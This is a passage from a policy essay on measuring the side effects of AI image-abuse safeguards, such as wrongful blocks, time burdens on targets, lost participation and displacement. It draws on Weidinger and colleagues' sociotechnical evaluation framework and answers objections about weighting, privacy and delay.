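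Over-refusal tests can already measure wrongful blocks. To show who is wrongly blocked, they would need to include harmless prompts that the people being protected actually write, such as a request for help with a police statement, and report results separately for each group.

Displacement is the hardest for a company to measure alone because the evidence is on other companies' sites, so outside researchers are better placed to measure it. Since October 2025, EU rules have let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, which could also help with the participation figures.

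X's option to block Grok edits had to be set for each picture, so it would have scored badly on the measure that is easiest to apply, the number of steps users must take. Meta's withdrawal of its Instagram image feature required no steps from users. Anyone could have worked this out in advance, without data on victims.

### Evaluations beyond the model

Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed widening AI evaluation in this way in 2023. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* distinguishes three layers: capability tests examine what a model produces, human interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and studies of systemic impact examine its effects on society. They found that most existing evaluations tested only capability, and that tests for pictures, audio and video lagged behind those for text.

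Wrongful blocks can mostly be measured in the first layer, steps and hours in the second, and participation and displacement in the third. This explains part of the gap in system cards, because a company can run a capability test on its own computers in a day before release, while a chilling effect appears only after a product has been in use for some time. Weidinger and colleagues would make model developers mainly responsible for testing capabilities, application developers for assessing human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for assessing systemic effects. One group of companies makes the model, the application and the platform for a product like Grok on X, so it has less excuse for measuring only the first layer.

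Later work has made parts of this more practical. *STAR* (2024), by Weidinger and other researchers, gives red-teamers precise instructions about which kind of harm and which demographic group to test, and has members of that group judge the results. The same method could test safeguards by having survivors judge whether a refusal was justified. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that evaluations should reflect how systems perform in the real world and that researchers should keep refining their metrics, as researchers in older safety fields do.

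Companies have moved some way in this direction. OpenAI explains in the Images 2.5 card that it now evaluates the risk of real harmful outcomes instead of only matching content to a list of categories. But the outcome it counts is still a picture on a user's screen, not what happens to the person in the picture. Researchers are only beginning to treat the side effects of safeguards as a subject of their own. *Advancing Interdisciplinary Approaches to Online Safety Research* (Wijenayake, Gray and colleagues, 2025) lists the unintended consequences of AI-driven safety tools among the topics for a research workshop.

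### Objections

The choice of weights is political, as the quick revocation of the revised Circular A-4 illustrates. If evaluators may give targets a higher weight, other groups will ask for one too, and a company could choose whichever weights favour the safeguard it already prefers. This is a good reason not to let companies publish a single weighted score, but a weaker objection to publishing losses by group, because an unweighted total also relies on a judgement that an hour counts the same whoever loses it. The choice of groups can be political as well, so a regulator should set the groups before companies collect the data.

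Lost speech is harder to put into the formula than lost time. Nobody knows how many pounds or hours a councillor's unwritten post about housing is worth, and the loss falls partly on her readers. Evaluators can instead count lost posts separately and state what each choice implies. If one safeguard saves 20,000 hours but results in 5,000 fewer posts, choosing it means treating a post as worth less than four hours. People may disagree with that valuation, but they can see the trade-off. Sometimes one safeguard is better on every measure, so no exchange rate is needed.

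Results from small groups are noisy, but this matters less when the gap between groups is large. An auditor needs about 200 harmless posts from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between wrongful block rates of 2 and 8 per cent. Detecting the difference between 2 and 3 per cent takes about 3,800 posts from each group. A modest audit can therefore find the kind of fourfold gap that does most damage, and auditors can combine data from several quarters to look for smaller gaps.

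Privacy is a more serious problem with small groups. A platform should not compile a list of survivors or transgender users to check its error rates. Volunteers can instead supply test posts and take part in timed trials, without the platform learning anything about its other users. The volunteers may be more confident than the people they represent, so their results will probably understate the burden.

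Some targets would rather do the work themselves. The earlier evidence on personal moderation showed that many users want to set their own filters, and a woman who spends an hour adjusting hers may consider it well spent. It would be wrong to count that hour as a burden merely because a company could have saved her the time. One workable rule is to count time as a burden only if she would be less protected than other users without spending it. An hour spent switching off strangers' access to her photographs would then count, but an hour spent fine-tuning settings that were already safe by default would not. Researchers can also offer targets both the tool and an automatic safeguard and record which they choose.

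The most urgent objection is that abuse continues during the evaluation. If a safeguard would prevent 30,000 fakes a year, waiting six months for a study of participation allows 15,000 more. In that case the company should introduce the safeguard at once and measure as it goes, perhaps by starting in some regions a few weeks before others. The timed trials and the tests for wrongful blocks can still run before the launch, because they take only days.

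When a new feature creates the risk, the argument about delay becomes a reason to wait. X added its edit button before it had an opt-out. If X had spent a month finding out how many steps people would need to protect their photographs, its users would have waited a month for a convenience, and nobody would have been less safe.
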